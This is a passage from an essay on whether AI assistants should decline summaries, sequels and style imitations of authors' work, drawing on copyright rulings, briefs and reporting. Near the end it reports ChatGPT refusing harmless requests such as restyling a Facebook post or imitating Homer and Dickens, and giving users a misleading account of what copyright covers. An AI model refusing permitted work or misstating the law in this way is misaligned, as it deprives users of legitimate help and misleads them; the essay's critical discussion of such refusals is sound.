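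The US Justice Department had taken a similar position in a statement to Stein on 1 September. According to Sag, who teaches law at Emory University, the statement's main example was Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked and later wrote books that competed with his for readers. The department suggested that if Chhabria were right, Didion would have owed Hemingway money every time she published. It also argued that nobody can own a genre, and it dismissed the Copyright Office's reasoning on dilution as "threadbare".

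### Is lawful competition a wrong?

The *Bridgerton* example is a serious problem for anyone who judges outputs by lost sales. Every new romance takes some readers from older ones. If it were wrong to take them, a first-time novelist would wrong Quinn just by writing a good book.

Chhabria replied that it matters how the competitor came to exist. Meta cited earlier cases in which courts had allowed competition from companies that copied software, but those companies had copied code only to learn how a machine functioned. A language model writes better because it has learned from the expression in authors' books, so its developer competes with authors partly by using their own work. This may be a good reason to pay authors, but the argument is harder to apply to one output, because a model draws on the same training whether it writes a romance or a cover letter.

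Human writers learn from books too, as Didion did. Judge William Alsup made much the same point in a case against Anthropic two days before the *Kadrey* ruling, when he compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write well. Chhabria answered that one person with a language model can produce countless competing works, which no schoolchild can do. This doesn't show that any single work is wrongful, but acts that do little harm individually can do a lot of harm together. Governments can reasonably limit a fishing fleet's total catch, for example, because a large fleet might empty a fishery even though no single boat would.

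The fishery also shows why dilution is a poor reason to refuse one user. One skipper who stays in harbour saves very few fish, so a quota works only because it covers every boat. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, which supports neither side, Sag (2026) similarly argues that, in law, individual rights are a poor fit for speculative, collective harms. An author who sues has to connect the loss to her own book, but dilution affects a whole genre at once.

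Defenders of the sales test can reply that an assistant's policy isn't a law. Authors Alliance worries that a legal rule against dilution would spread beyond AI, arguing in a brief Kang quotes that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it". But a company's policy restrains only that company's assistants. Companies also decline plenty of lawful requests, so Quinn's lack of a legal claim doesn't oblige OpenAI or Anthropic to help her competitors.

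This reply answers the legal objection, but refusing still harms new writers and readers. A new writer who uses an assistant to finish a first romance is competing with Quinn, but she is also one of the up-and-coming authors whom Chhabria hoped to protect from a flood of AI-generated books. If the assistant turns her away to protect existing sales, it favours established writers over newcomers. Readers also lose the book she would have written, which some might have preferred.

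Not all critics of dilution dismiss indirect harm. Sag argues that "indirect expressive substitution" may count as market harm in appropriate circumstances, and he treats it separately from dilution. Elsewhere, he imagines a model trained only on the *Harry Potter* novels that reliably writes new stories closely reproducing J. K. Rowling's characters, settings and plots. He thinks a court could learn something from those outputs about the copying behind them. Such stories follow one author's work much more closely than a generic romance does, so it is easier to say whose sales they might take.

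### What the view implies for one conversation

The dilution argument points to licensing, rather than refusal, as the remedy. Chhabria explained that a company whose fair use defence fails will often have to pay for a licence and can then carry on. He also said the right comparison is with a world in which developers hadn't trained their models on copyrighted books. Both points concern how a developer gets its training data and whether it pays for it, so they don't give an assistant a reason to refuse a particular user.

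The sales test is therefore most useful for direct substitution, and of the three kinds of request, it applies best to detailed summaries. Suppose a user names a history book published last week and asks for a detailed summary of every chapter to avoid buying it. The assistant can identify the book, which is on sale, and the user has mentioned a purchase that the summary might replace. On this view, the assistant should explain the main argument and decline the chapter-by-chapter summary. The case for declining is weaker if the user already owns the book or is deciding whether to buy it.

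A sequel to Martin's novels is a harder case for the test, since *The Winds of Winter* has no sales yet for it to replace. Martin's readers also want his own ending, and Chhabria doubted that AI-generated books would take many sales from well-known authors whom readers seek out by name. A page in Ben Lerner's style for private use is even less likely to replace one of his novels. The case for refusing these two requests therefore needs either evidence that readers accept such text in place of the authors' books or a reason unrelated to sales.

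If Chhabria's expectations are right, a rule that depends on names would also protect the wrong people. Users who name an author will usually name a famous one, and famous authors have the least to fear from dilution. The little-known author of a gardening book may lose more sales when people who have never heard of her ask an assistant about their roses. The assistant can't protect her by checking requests for her name, and it can't reasonably refuse all questions about roses.

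It is sometimes easier to tell from the product than from the user whether an output is likely to replace a sale. Chhabria suggested that training a model specifically to create competing works might be less transformative than training a general-purpose one, and the case against ROSS depended largely on what its search engine was for. Suppose a company's system prompt tells an assistant to write complete summaries of current bestsellers for subscribers who don't want to pay for the books. That company is advertising a substitute, much as ROSS did. The assistant can decline without guessing what any one reader would have bought, and its refusal affects every subscriber.

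## The view that assistants should decline what wrongs the creator, whether or not a sale is lost

Some creators object to AI outputs that cost them no money. The fan-fiction writer whose reader used ChatGPT to continue her story before she did was posting it for free. Friedman (2023), who reports on the publishing industry, wrote on her blog that she didn't care that people pirated her work. She was angry that someone was selling books on Amazon under her name that she hadn't written.

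People who hold this view defend it on four grounds: the creator's consent, control over an unfinished story, honest attribution, and the livelihood and standing of working artists. Someone can accept one of these grounds and reject the rest, and each supports declining different requests.

### Consent to the use of the work

A model that writes like Ben Lerner has probably learned from his novels, and Lerner may never have offered them for that purpose. In *AI Art is Theft*, Goetze (2024), a philosopher at Cornell University, builds a moral argument from artists' protests about this kind of use. He accepts that artists still have their originals and that image generators seldom produce near-copies, but argues that developers took the artists' labour. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke held that people own their labour and therefore own what they make by working on materials that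 are free for anyone to use. One protesting artist compared AI training to robots that harvest a farmer's wheat without asking and deliver it to bakers, who do real work but had no right to the wheat.

Goetze argues that training a model on people's work without permission differs from writers learning from each other's books, because artists share work on an understanding about who will use it and why. They expect other people to study it and generally welcome that. Until recently, most didn't know that companies were collecting billions of images to train models, so they can't have agreed to it. Goetze compares them to people who post personal news for their friends and then find that the platform uses it to target advertisements.

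This answer gets weaker with time, because anyone who publishes a novel in 2026 knows that developers may train on it, though knowing this isn't the same as agreeing to it. *Don't train your model on my novel* describes copyright-page statements that forbid AI training, which appear in a sizeable minority of recent novels but probably have no legal force. In a 2025 survey of 332 British novelists, agents and publishing staff, 86% wanted developers to get permission before using any work, according to the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*.

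In *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*, Bozenhard (2026) gives another reason for treating models differently from people. We can ask a human writer to justify how she used someone else's work. James Joyce deserves praise for what he did with Homer's *Odyssey* in *Ulysses*, and plagiarists deserve blame, but nobody can hold a model responsible in this way. However, when a person asks an assistant for a pastiche, that person decides what to do with it and can still answer for its use.

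Like Chhabria's reply about dilution, both arguments are mainly about training, which a refusal can't undo. They support a refusal only if a request naming Lerner relies on his contribution in particular, and if a company shouldn't keep profiting from what it took without asking.

*Opt-In Art* (2024) describes an image model that can learn an artistic style from a few examples, without having trained on large collections of human art. Such a model is a useful test of how far objections based on consent extend. Suppose a painter gives it ten of her pictures and asks for an eleventh. Nobody can object that she didn't consent. If a stranger uploads the same pictures against her wishes, the objection applies, though it is now the stranger who is ignoring her wishes. If the stranger only describes her style in words, nobody has used her pictures. She may still hate the result, but she needs a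 different ground for complaint.

Consent to training has no settled legal form. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* proposes a new right for copyright holders over AI training on their work. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) recommends a system that would give creators more control over their style and likeness. For example, an illustrator might allow training on her work but forbid pictures in her style.

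### An author's claim to end a series

George R. R. Martin objected to unauthorised sequels long before ChatGPT existed. In *Someone Is Angry On the Internet*, Martin (2010) called consent "the heart of this issue", but he also wanted control over what other writers did with his characters. He lets them use his characters in the shared series *Wild Cards*, where he reviews their stories and can rule that a character would never say a certain line. "No one gets to abuse the people of Westeros but me", he wrote of the land where most of *A Song of Ice and Fire* is set, and he gives nobody permission to use the characters from that series.

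The best argument for his position is that an ending changes what came before it. If the last volume reveals that a trusted adviser was a traitor, readers will see his scenes in the first volume differently. A novelist who has published five volumes of seven is still deciding what those five mean, and anyone else who writes the ending takes over part of that decision. The author may prefer no ending to someone else's. IBTimes UK reports that Martin insists a human will finish *The Winds of Winter* or it will stay unfinished. Other novelists share his dislike of machine-written fiction. In the University of Cambridge survey, 97% of the 258 novelists were "extremely negative" about AI writing whole novels, though that figure covers all novels, not only sequels.

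Martin also had practical reasons. The fantasy writer Marion Zimmer Bradley encouraged fan stories set in the world of her *Darkover* books until she found that a fan had used an idea similar to one in her novel in progress. She offered a token payment and an acknowledgement, but the fan demanded co-authorship and half the money, and Bradley abandoned the book. A model trained on Martin's five volumes might produce something close to the ending he has planned, and if a fan posted it first, he could face a similar dispute. Martin's argument that authors lose a copyright they don't defend is weaker. That is closer to how trademarks work, and an author can generally tolerate fan fiction without losing any rights.

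Many authors tolerate fan fiction, and some encourage it, as Martin acknowledged. Techdirt's *Some Fiction About Fan Fiction* (2010) replied that his own stories stay the same whatever other people do with his characters. HuffPost pointed out that nearly every Shakespeare play drew on an existing story, and argued that authors can't control what readers imagine about their published books.

These replies are convincing about a story that a fan writes and labels as fan fiction. Anyone who accepts them but still wants assistants to decline has to explain what is different about an assistant. A company makes money from the assistant, for one. Also, few fans will spend a year writing a sequel, while ChatGPT could produce a different *Winds of Winter* for every reader tired of waiting. But neither difference makes any single machine-written sequel worse for Martin than one a fan wrote.

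A creator's control also can't include a veto over criticism or parody. Martin might dislike a sketch in which his characters besiege his house until he finishes the book, or an essay arguing that he has lost control of the plot. An assistant should help with both, because they comment on the series rather than substitute for its next volume. A similar problem arises when people borrow the artistic style of a cultural group they don't belong to. C. Thi Nguyen and Matthew Strohl argue that the group's settled beliefs about whether the borrowing has breached its intimacy can't be wrong. Dodd (2021), in *Style Appropriation, Intimacy, and Expressiveness*, thinks they can be. For a single author, Dodd's position seems right, because Martin's objection to a work doesn't prove that anyone has wronged him.

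The law recognises part of this claim to control. Article 12 of the Berne Convention, an international copyright treaty, gives authors a right over adaptations much like the US right over derivative works. They can sell that right, so a publisher or film studio may be the one entitled to refuse a sequel. Article 6bis adds moral rights, which authors keep even after such a sale. One of these, the right of integrity, lets an author object to a distortion of a work, or other derogatory action in relation to it, that would be "prejudicial to his honor or reputation". A pornographic *Winds of Winter* might meet that condition, but a competent ending that Martin merely dislikes probably wouldn't.

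According to BGR, Liam Swayne had ChatGPT generate an outline for Martin's two missing volumes, expand it, and write the books. On this view, ChatGPT should have declined, but it could still have discussed which plot lines remain open and how they might end, as Martin's readers have done for years.

### Books sold under an author's name

The books that angered Friedman had titles such as *How to Write and Publish an eBook Quickly and Make Money*, which is close to what she writes about. She suspected AI because she had often asked chatbots what Jane Friedman would say about a topic, and the opening pages read like the answers. Quartz reported that one reader who bought two of the books first assumed Friedman was trying a publishing experiment, then began to doubt that she had written them and contacted her.

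That reader paid for something falsely attributed, which makes attribution the easiest of the four grounds to defend. It doesn't depend on the author's feelings or on a theory about who owns a style. Human writers' freedom to imitate each other doesn't weaken it, because that freedom doesn't extend to signing each other's names.

Even so, Friedman had trouble finding a rule that covered her case. The right of attribution in Article 6bis lets authors claim authorship of their own work, but she wanted to deny writing books that weren't hers. Amazon asked for her trademark registration numbers and closed the case when she said she had none. After she wrote about the books publicly, they were gone by the next morning. She credited much of this to her prominence and worried about less prominent authors. One author told her about having to report 29 illegitimate books in a week.

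*When Style Becomes Substance* (2026) recommends using the right of publicity, which protects the commercial value of a person's identity and, in the United States, varies by state. It argues that style has become a proxy for artistic identity, so the right could protect style too. Friedman didn't need a right that broad, because a false name deceives buyers. A page that sounds like Lerner but is labeled "pastiche" deceives nobody. If style alone counted as identity, honest imitators and parodists might need permission.

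False attribution can damage a reputation even when nothing is for sale. Goetze recounts that far-right trolls edited racist messages into Sarah Andersen's comics, and Andersen had to explain to angry readers that the edited versions weren't hers. Soon after, she learned that image generators could mimic parts of her style. The imitations were crude at the time, but better ones would let the same people harass her on a much larger scale.

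On this ground, an assistant should decline to write a publishing guide with Friedman's name on the title page, unless it has good reason to think she is the user. It can explain what she would probably say about finding an agent, which is the kind of question she asked chatbots herself. A dishonest user could still request an unsigned guide and add her name later. The assistant cannot prevent that, so Amazon is better placed to stop this kind of fraud.

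### The livelihood and standing of working artists

An artist can keep every customer and still feel that people value the work less. Creative Commons (2023), which writes free licences for sharing creative work, noted that artists may feel this way when anyone can imitate their style by adding a few words to a prompt. The artist Karla Ortiz said of the images that developers had used: "That data is my artwork, that's my life. It feels like my identity."

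Goetze connects these feelings to the political philosopher John Rawls, who counted the social bases of self-respect among the goods that a just society distributes fairly. People's self-respect depends partly on how others treat them, so developers who keep overriding artists' wishes can do it lasting damage. Users of the image generator Stable Diffusion often put the name of Greg Rutkowski, a Polish fantasy artist, in their prompts because it reliably improved the pictures. The company behind the generator disabled this use of his name only after he objected in public.

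Concern about standing is partly concern for others. Most of the queer artists interviewed for *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) made no money from their art, yet they often worried about how AI would affect artists who did.

The Studio Ghibli-style pictures that ChatGPT users made in March 2025 are a good test of this ground, because the other grounds explain little of the anger about them. People were unlikely to mistake a family photo for a film frame, and the pictures didn't continue any story. OpenAI called them "truly delightful and inspired original fan creations", according to UNB, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, used one as his profile picture.

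Critics quoted Hayao Miyazaki. *Inside the history of ChatGPT's viral Studio Ghibli-style images* (O'Brien and Parvini, 2025) recalled that he had been "utterly disgusted" by an AI demonstration, and 404 Media's *Hayao Miyazaki, Who Said AI Is 'Insult to Life Itself'* traced the remark in its title to a 2016 documentary, so both quotations were nine years old. In mid-April 2025, the European Commission's *Studio Ghibli vs AI* noted that Miyazaki had not spoken directly about the new Ghibli-style pictures. Megumi Ishitani, a director known for her work on the anime *One Piece*, did condemn them. Her objection matters if the complaint is about how companies treat animators, but it is weak evidence of what Miyazaki wants.

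A parent who turns a photo of a child into a cartoon for the fridge insults nobody. It makes more sense to blame OpenAI, which offered as a novelty for memes a style that animators had spent decades developing. If that was wrong, the company could stop promoting the feature or remove it without having the assistant judge each parent's reasons.

Refusing to imitate artists would also protect their livelihoods less than it might seem. Clementine Collett, who ran the University of Cambridge survey, says most authors can't live on their novels and depend on work such as copywriting and translation, which AI is making scarcer. An assistant that won't imitate novelists but still writes advertising copy does nothing to prevent that loss. Silk (2025), a philosopher, argues that art as a whole may not suffer if fewer people earn a living from it while more people make it for themselves. He still thinks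 artists may deserve compensation or protection, but warns against remedies that expand copyright too far or suppress expression.

Article 6bis doesn't protect the standing of artists as a group. An author has to point to some action in relation to a particular work, and a style isn't a work.

### Death, fame and permission

An author's death weakens the case for control. Charles Dickens died halfway through *The Mystery of Edwin Drood*, so a new ending can't appear before his own. If an author who died last year had asked that nobody continue her series, her request would still deserve some respect, particularly while her family and first readers are alive. The Berne Convention generally requires moral rights to last at least as long as economic rights, and so at least fifty years after death, though it lets some countries end some of them earlier. Death makes little difference to attribution,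 because a forged Dickens letter still deceives its buyer.

Putting someone's name on a book they didn't write is wrong even if they are famous. Famous authors can get the fraud stopped more easily, as Friedman found, so obscure authors need more help from the companies involved. Famous authors also attract more criticism and parody, and an assistant shouldn't be more reluctant to help with these because the target is well known.

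Specific permission removes the objections about consent and control. H. P. Lovecraft, the horror writer, encouraged his friends to borrow from his Cthulhu stories, and other writers still do. Martin thought Lovecraft lost control of his own creations through this generosity, but that was Lovecraft's choice. Permission counts for less when artists have no realistic way to refuse. Bozenhard points out that Meta trains AI on public Instagram and Facebook posts going back to 2007, and that many artists can't reasonably leave because people see their work there. An author can agree to let a ghostwriter use her name, but one illustrator's permission doesn't settle what a company owes other illustrators.

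### When nobody else sees the output

If a user reads a machine-written sequel once and deletes it, the objection about attribution doesn't apply, because the only reader knows where the text came from. The objection about consent to training remains, because the developer used the books whether or not the user shares the sequel, but it applies just as much to the assistant's other answers. The objection about standing hardly applies to one private story, though it could apply to a company that advertises private sequels to millions of people.

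Control is harder to judge. Writing a private sequel is close to daydreaming about how the series ends, which no author can reasonably forbid. But the fan-fiction writer was hurt by something her reader did alone. Her distress is a good reason for a considerate reader to stop, or at least to ask her first, but a weaker reason for an assistant to refuse, since the reader took nothing from her story and was still waiting for the next chapter.

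Some requests make it obvious that the user plans to publish. Someone who asks for a complete *Winds of Winter* with Martin's name on the cover, a copyright page and a sales description for Amazon is preparing to deceive buyers. The assistant should decline, even if it would write the next chapter for someone who probably just wants to read it on the train.

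## The view that assistants should help unless the output is an unlawful copy

On this view, an assistant should write an unofficial next chapter for someone who wants to read it on the train, unless the result would be an unlawful copy. The reader deceives nobody and might not have bought anything otherwise. People who hold this view start from what the user gains, and they want legislators and courts, not software companies, to decide how much control a creator has.

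### Style as common property

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), in a brief supporting Anthropic against music publishers, used a song as an example of what copyright doesn't cover. A rap version with the same lyrics could harm a market that belongs to the songwriter, but a new song in the same musical style, or one inspired by the love story behind the original, uses nothing the songwriter owns, even if some listeners prefer it.

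Turning this into a rule for assistants requires the further premise that people may get help with whatever they may lawfully do alone. A creative-writing teacher who knows Ben Lerner's novels can show a student how Lerner lets a sentence double back on itself. Nobody thinks the teacher needs Lerner's permission, and on this view ChatGPT doesn't need it either.

Writers also learn by imitation. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) used Joan Didion's typing out of Hemingway to defend the training of models, but the story is at least as good a defence of pastiche. However, Didion did the typing herself, and a student who receives a finished Hemingway pastiche gets no practice. She learns more if the assistant writes the same scene in three styles for her to compare, or marks the places where her own attempt stops sounding like him. Both tasks require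 an assistant that is willing to imitate, so the argument from learning supports short imitations well, but it gives little support to generating a 400-page novel that the user never works on.

In *Elements of Style*, Sobel (2024) calls the slogan "You can't copyright style" meaningless at best, because some of what people call style is protected expression. His article is mainly about images, where style can include recurring figures and arrangements. For prose, it is safer to say that nobody owns a general style, such as Lerner's use of self-doubting narrators.

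### What users want the text for

The Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that blind and low-vision people rely on AI summaries, which are often easier for them to use than websites or ordinary search tools. It was answering publishers in the Anthropic case, who had complained that such summaries compete with their content. The Foundation also described people with motor impairments who make pictures by dictating prompts because they can't comfortably hold a brush. A rule against outputs that replace a purchase would need exceptions for these users, and an assistant usually can't tell who they are.

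Other people use a summary to decide whether to read the book. A reader who learns from it that a book about a war covers only one battle may decide not to buy it. The author loses a sale, but an accurate review could have had the same effect.

Translation is a harder case for this view. Suppose a Hungarian reader wants to read an American novel that has never been published in Hungarian. The assistant's translation would not replace an existing Hungarian edition, but a full translation is a derivative work, which the copyright owner controls. A rule that defers to the law would let the assistant translate passages she pastes in but might stop it from translating the whole book, even though her interest in reading it is as legitimate as any other reader's.

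Many people who ask for a summary would never have bought the book. In the invented case of the historian, 50,000 people ask for a summary and she loses a net $6,000, but only 3,000 of them would otherwise have bought her book. If the other 47,000 each valued the summary at 20 cents, an assistant that refused would save her $6,000 but deprive them of summaries worth $9,400.

That sum doesn't account for how much each loss matters to the person who bears it. The 47,000 would barely notice losing 20 cents' worth of help each, while $6,000 might decide whether she can afford a research trip for her next book. The sum also depends on how many askers are really lost buyers. Still, it shows why an estimate of lost sales can't settle the matter on its own. The Department of Justice pointed out that the fourth fair use factor in copyright law may also include the public benefits of the copying, and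 quoted an appeals court's description of the public as copyright's "ultimate, primary intended beneficiary".

### Book reports, lyrics and paywalls

Defenders of this view worry that rules made for AI summaries will spread to human ones. In October 2025, Judge Stein let authors proceed with their claim over ChatGPT's summaries. In *Copyright Winter is Coming (to Wikipedia?)*, Sag called the opinion a "fundamental assault" on the distinction between ideas and expression in fiction. The judge discussed a summary of the 694-page novel *A Game of Thrones* that was about 580 words long. Wikipedia's plot summary is about 800 words, and Sag saw no reason why one would infringe and the other would not. Techdirt's *Book Reports Potentially Copyright Infringing, Thanks To Court Attacks On LLMs* extended the point to schoolchildren's book reports.

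Techdirt's headline overstates the ruling. Judge Stein refused to dismiss the case at an early stage and had yet to consider fair use, which could protect the summary. Techdirt conceded that publishers were unlikely to sue a classroom, but noted that getting a ruling on fair use can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so a small website may be unable to afford the defence.

For an assistant's policy, the length of a summary matters more than the alarm about summaries. A summary with less than one word for each page of a novel can't substitute for the novel. But *A Game of Thrones* has 73 chapters, so a summary with 300 words per chapter would run to about 22,000 words. The comparison with Wikipedia supports allowing the short summary but has little bearing on the long one.

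Mowshowitz made a different distinction in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. He objected that OpenAI's two examples of respecting creators, song lyrics and a paywalled article, are not alike, because lyrics are easy to find and a paywalled article isn't free to read. When his children were playing the theme from *Ghostbusters*, he searched for the lyrics and had all of them within five seconds. He thought the assistant should answer a request for lyrics with a link to them. For the article, he would allow its title or a one-sentence takeaway, and he wanted the assistant to become cautious soon after that.

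He was asking what the user could already get without the assistant, which is a better guide to harm than the number of copied words. Copyright covers lyrics however easy they are to find, so this isn't the legal test. Many free lyrics sites have licences from music publishers, so the link is a better answer than either the full text or a refusal, because the user gets every word and the songwriter may still be paid.

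### An assistant as a licensing authority

To apply a sales test, an assistant has to guess, within seconds and from one message, what the user would have bought, what else is available and how other readers would behave. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria had expert reports and years of litigation to draw on, and he still found no adequate evidence of lost sales. If the assistant guesses wrong, the user gets no hearing and usually no appeal, and the affected author never finds out.

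Geddes (2024) observed in *How Art Became Posthuman* that many companies automatically block or alter prompts that would retrieve copyrighted content, even though fair use depends on the facts of each case. In a later paper, she reported asking ChatGPT for a picture of Captain America as a queer Black man from Brooklyn. It refused under a policy against generating certain copyrighted characters. Christopher Buccafusco, reviewing the paper for Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend new scholarship, thought the picture would probably have been fair use. He compared the problem to YouTube, where studies have found that the system for taking down infringing videos removes many lawful ones. Users often can't find out which rule led to a refusal, and Buccafusco allowed that some refusals of this kind might be due to a rule about sexual content rather than copyright.

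The same review reports the legal scholar Ben Sobel's complaint that AI companies are inconsistent, because they rely on a generous reading of fair use when they copy books for training but deny their users the benefit of it.

Companies probably have the right to decline even lawful requests. In *AI + 1A*, Bartholdi (2026) argues that the First Amendment gives Americans a right to receive information from AI, but equally protects a company's choices about its guardrails. The user's right applies only against the government, so it gives nobody grounds to sue OpenAI for refusing to draw Captain America. Critics can reasonably ask for openness, though. Researchers in the University of Chicago's computer science department studied the content policies of generative AI tools and recommended making the policies more transparent.

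Predictions of market harm have been wrong before, which is some reason for modesty about new ones. The Electronic Frontier Foundation recalls that film studios fought the home video recorder as a mortal threat, lost in the Supreme Court, and then found that the recorder had created a rental market. Portrait painters feared the camera but later earned money by selling photographic reproductions of their pictures. An advocate chose both examples, however, and there are counterexamples, such as the fall in recorded music sales for years after file sharing began.

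The third view also requires the assistant to guess, because it is hard to tell whether an output is an unlawful copy. Sobel calls the test of substantial similarity "notoriously erratic", and fair use adds four more factors. An assistant that applied them strictly would have to decide legal questions as well as check permissions. Most people who hold this view would accept a rougher rule, under which the assistant declines clear copies, helps with everything doubtful, and leaves the courts to deal with users who publish.

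### Who runs into the refusals

A change to ChatGPT in July 2026 offers a test of these worries. According to The Next Web's *ChatGPT has quietly stopped writing like your favourite author* (2026), an audit published on 15 July found that ChatGPT refused to imitate living authors but would still imitate dead ones. By 27 July it was refusing to imitate dead authors too. OpenAI did not announce the change, which made ChatGPT stricter than the company's written policy, as The Next Web found no rule about prose style in the Model Spec of the previous December.

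The requests that reporters tried were mostly harmless. Hajdari (2026), in *Copyright win*, describes a user who asks ChatGPT to rewrite their own Facebook post in the style of the horror novelist Stephen King, and ChatGPT refuses. Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT can no longer help rip off your favorite author*, asked it to rewrite the opening of the *Odyssey* as King might have written it, and it refused that too. Homer could not have lost sales to this rewrite, and a single paragraph for a journalist would hardly have reduced King's.

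When asked for a mystery in Agatha Christie's style, ChatGPT said that her works are still under copyright. The Next Web inferred that ChatGPT now imitates only authors whose work is out of copyright, but the same article lists Charles Dickens, who died in 1870, among the writers it wouldn't imitate. ChatGPT's explanation also misleads users who believe it into thinking that copyright in Christie's novels covers her general way of building a mystery, which it doesn't. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had warned about guardrails that give the public a false idea of what the law allows.

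People who sell imitations can get around the rule more easily than these users because they have more reason to try. Hajdari notes that it may still work to describe an author's style without naming the author. When a tester asked ChatGPT to imitate John Steinbeck, it declined but then, unasked, wrote 750 words about hardship in the Depression. That text competes with Steinbeck's novels about as much as a pastiche would have.

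Refusals seem likely to affect harmless users far more often than sellers, but none of this proves it. Reporters choose to test requests whose refusal will look absurd. A few heavy users also made most of the fiction requests that Gupta and colleagues studied, and nobody knows how many of them were selling the results. If those heavy users also get most of the refusals, the typical refusal may not affect someone restyling a Facebook post.

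A developer can also make an assistant less blunt without making it more permissive. Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues (2025), in *Nine Ways to Break Copyright Law and Why Our LLM Won't*, found that safeguards relied mainly on filters that refuse requests, which often made the models less useful. They proposed a model that answers in a form fair use would allow. If a user requested a whole chapter, such a model might discuss it and include two short quotations instead of refusing.

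### If another tool will do it anyway

Refusal protects a creator only if it stops the output from being made or read. The Next Web reports that when ChatGPT stopped imitating living authors, Perplexity also refused, but Claude and Microsoft's Copilot complied with caveats about originality, and Google's Gemini complied without any. A user whom ChatGPT refused could still quickly get a page in Stephen King's style from another assistant.

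People can also download a model and run it on their own computer, where no company sees the request. They can then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of texts, such as one novelist's books. Zack Thoutt trained a network on Martin's five volumes before ChatGPT existed. Supporters of this view argue that if the imitation will exist whatever OpenAI decides, refusing delays the user without helping the author. Mowshowitz similarly argued that users who can't get erotic writing from ChatGPT will go elsewhere.

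One reply is that most people won't go elsewhere. They use the assistant they already have, on its default settings, and few will install a model to get a summary. Declining by default can therefore recover some ordinary sales lost to summaries, but it does much less against organised imitation. A would-be buyer who is refused a summary of every chapter of a new history may well buy the book, but someone planning to sell fifty fake Jane Friedman guides will take the time to find another tool.

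A second reply is that scale matters, since a fan with a fine-tuned model makes one sequel and a popular assistant can make a million. Even a small obstacle can matter a good deal when it applies to many people. Mowshowitz noticed the same effect of scale when he discussed privacy. He doesn't mind if a person spends thirty seconds finding his email address, but he wouldn't want a script to save everyone those thirty seconds.

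Being replaceable also doesn't remove responsibility. A bookshop that knowingly stocks the fake Friedman guides does wrong even if the shop next door stocks them too. Otherwise, each shop could excuse itself by pointing at the other, and neither would be to blame for a fraud that both profited from. I think this reply is right about fraud, but it can't show that a pastiche is wrong. Someone who thinks a labelled page of imitation Lerner wrongs nobody will see no wrong for a company to be responsible for, even if it is the only supplier.

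### Licences, payment and labels

Besides refusing or helping for free, a company could write the pastiche and pay the author, or write it and clearly label it as a pastiche.

Licensing was the only issue to draw more comment than dilution in the 56 briefs filed in the OpenAI litigation, according to Kang. Much of the dispute is about training. The Copyright Office favours voluntary licences and would consider collective ones if gaps in the market persist, while the administration warns that court-imposed licences would entrench the largest companies, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*. Sag adds that collecting societies such as ASCAP, which licenses music, can handle millions of rights, but training data involves billions.

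That objection is much weaker for outputs. A company offering licensed imitations needs agreements only with the authors users name, and it can begin with a few hundred. If a novelist agrees to five cents per imitation and users request 200,000 in a year, she earns $10,000 and users get what they asked for. If she says no, the assistant can offer a story with similar themes.

Music companies have gone furthest in this direction. In November 2025 Warner Music settled its lawsuit against Suno and licensed the service, on terms that let artists and songwriters choose whether new AI-generated music may use their names, voices and compositions. Universal Music had settled with Suno's rival Udio a month earlier, with a licensed service planned for 2026. Sag's *The Mouse and the Model* discusses a third agreement, from December 2025, in which Disney licensed more than 200 characters to OpenAI for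 its Sora video generator. Disney opted in as owner, and the animators who drew the characters had no separate say. The Next Web's July 2026 article mentions a deal between OpenAI and the picture agency Getty, and a photographer might ask whether photographers had a say in that one.

The software company Grammarly offered "expert review", which suggested revisions from the perspective of named writers without an opt-in. One of them, the technology journalist Casey Newton, hadn't known about it. AppleInsider's *Grammarly wisely killed off feature that plagiarized top writers' voices* reports that Grammarly withdrew the feature.

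Payment has a drawback for people who think style should stay free. Once companies routinely pay to imitate novelists, unpaid imitation starts to look like theft, and a student or small developer may feel obliged to buy permission the law doesn't require. A licence for the author's name and cooperation avoids some of this, because the company would be paying for something it couldn't take without her consent, such as notes on her drafts or her approval of the results.

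Disclosure is easier. An assistant can head a story "an imitation of Ben Lerner, written by AI", which addresses the worry about false attribution as long as the label stays on, but a seller will delete it. The label also doesn't help a historian whose readers are content with the summary. In the University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), a researcher who had studied such imitations asked for disclosure together with records of where a text came from and licences that authors could accept or refuse, rather than relying on any one measure.

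### Where this view would still decline

On this view, an assistant should not reproduce a recent novel chapter by chapter. The Department of Justice, which sides with OpenAI on training, accepts that an output may fall outside fair use if the model reconstructs an original work and distributes it. Stories like those from Sag's imagined Harry Potter model may also fall outside fair use. An assistant should also decline to bypass a paywall, or to translate a whole copyrighted novel for someone who plans to sell the translation.

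Refusing the fake Friedman guides requires a reason other than copying, because they might not copy any of her sentences. If the guides are unlawful, it is because they deceive buyers or misuse her name. People who hold this view can consistently refuse them, since they don't object to companies obeying the law. Grammarly's feature is a harder case because it gave writing advice that anyone may give, but used real people's names to sell it.

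Deferring to the law can also make this view stricter than its supporters might like. A fan's private version of *The Winds of Winter* may do Martin no measurable harm, and the fan may enjoy it enormously. But if a court would call it an infringing derivative work, an assistant that follows this rule has to decline to write it, even though it would still imitate Lerner's style for anyone who asks.

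## How far the law already settles summaries, sequels and style

An assistant can follow copyright law only where the law is clear, and for AI outputs much of it is still undecided. The most relevant US rulings came early in lawsuits, at the pleading stage, when a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and decides only whether they could add up to a valid case. On other questions, lawyers rely on older cases about books that people wrote.

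### Summaries of novels

On 27 October 2025 Judge Stein let a group of authors proceed with their claim that ChatGPT's outputs infringe their copyright. Cullen and Dykman's *AI Lawsuits are Coming* (2025) explains that the plaintiffs had to allege both that OpenAI had copied their books and that the outputs were substantially similar to the parts copyright protects. They easily met the first requirement by alleging that OpenAI had trained its models on the books.

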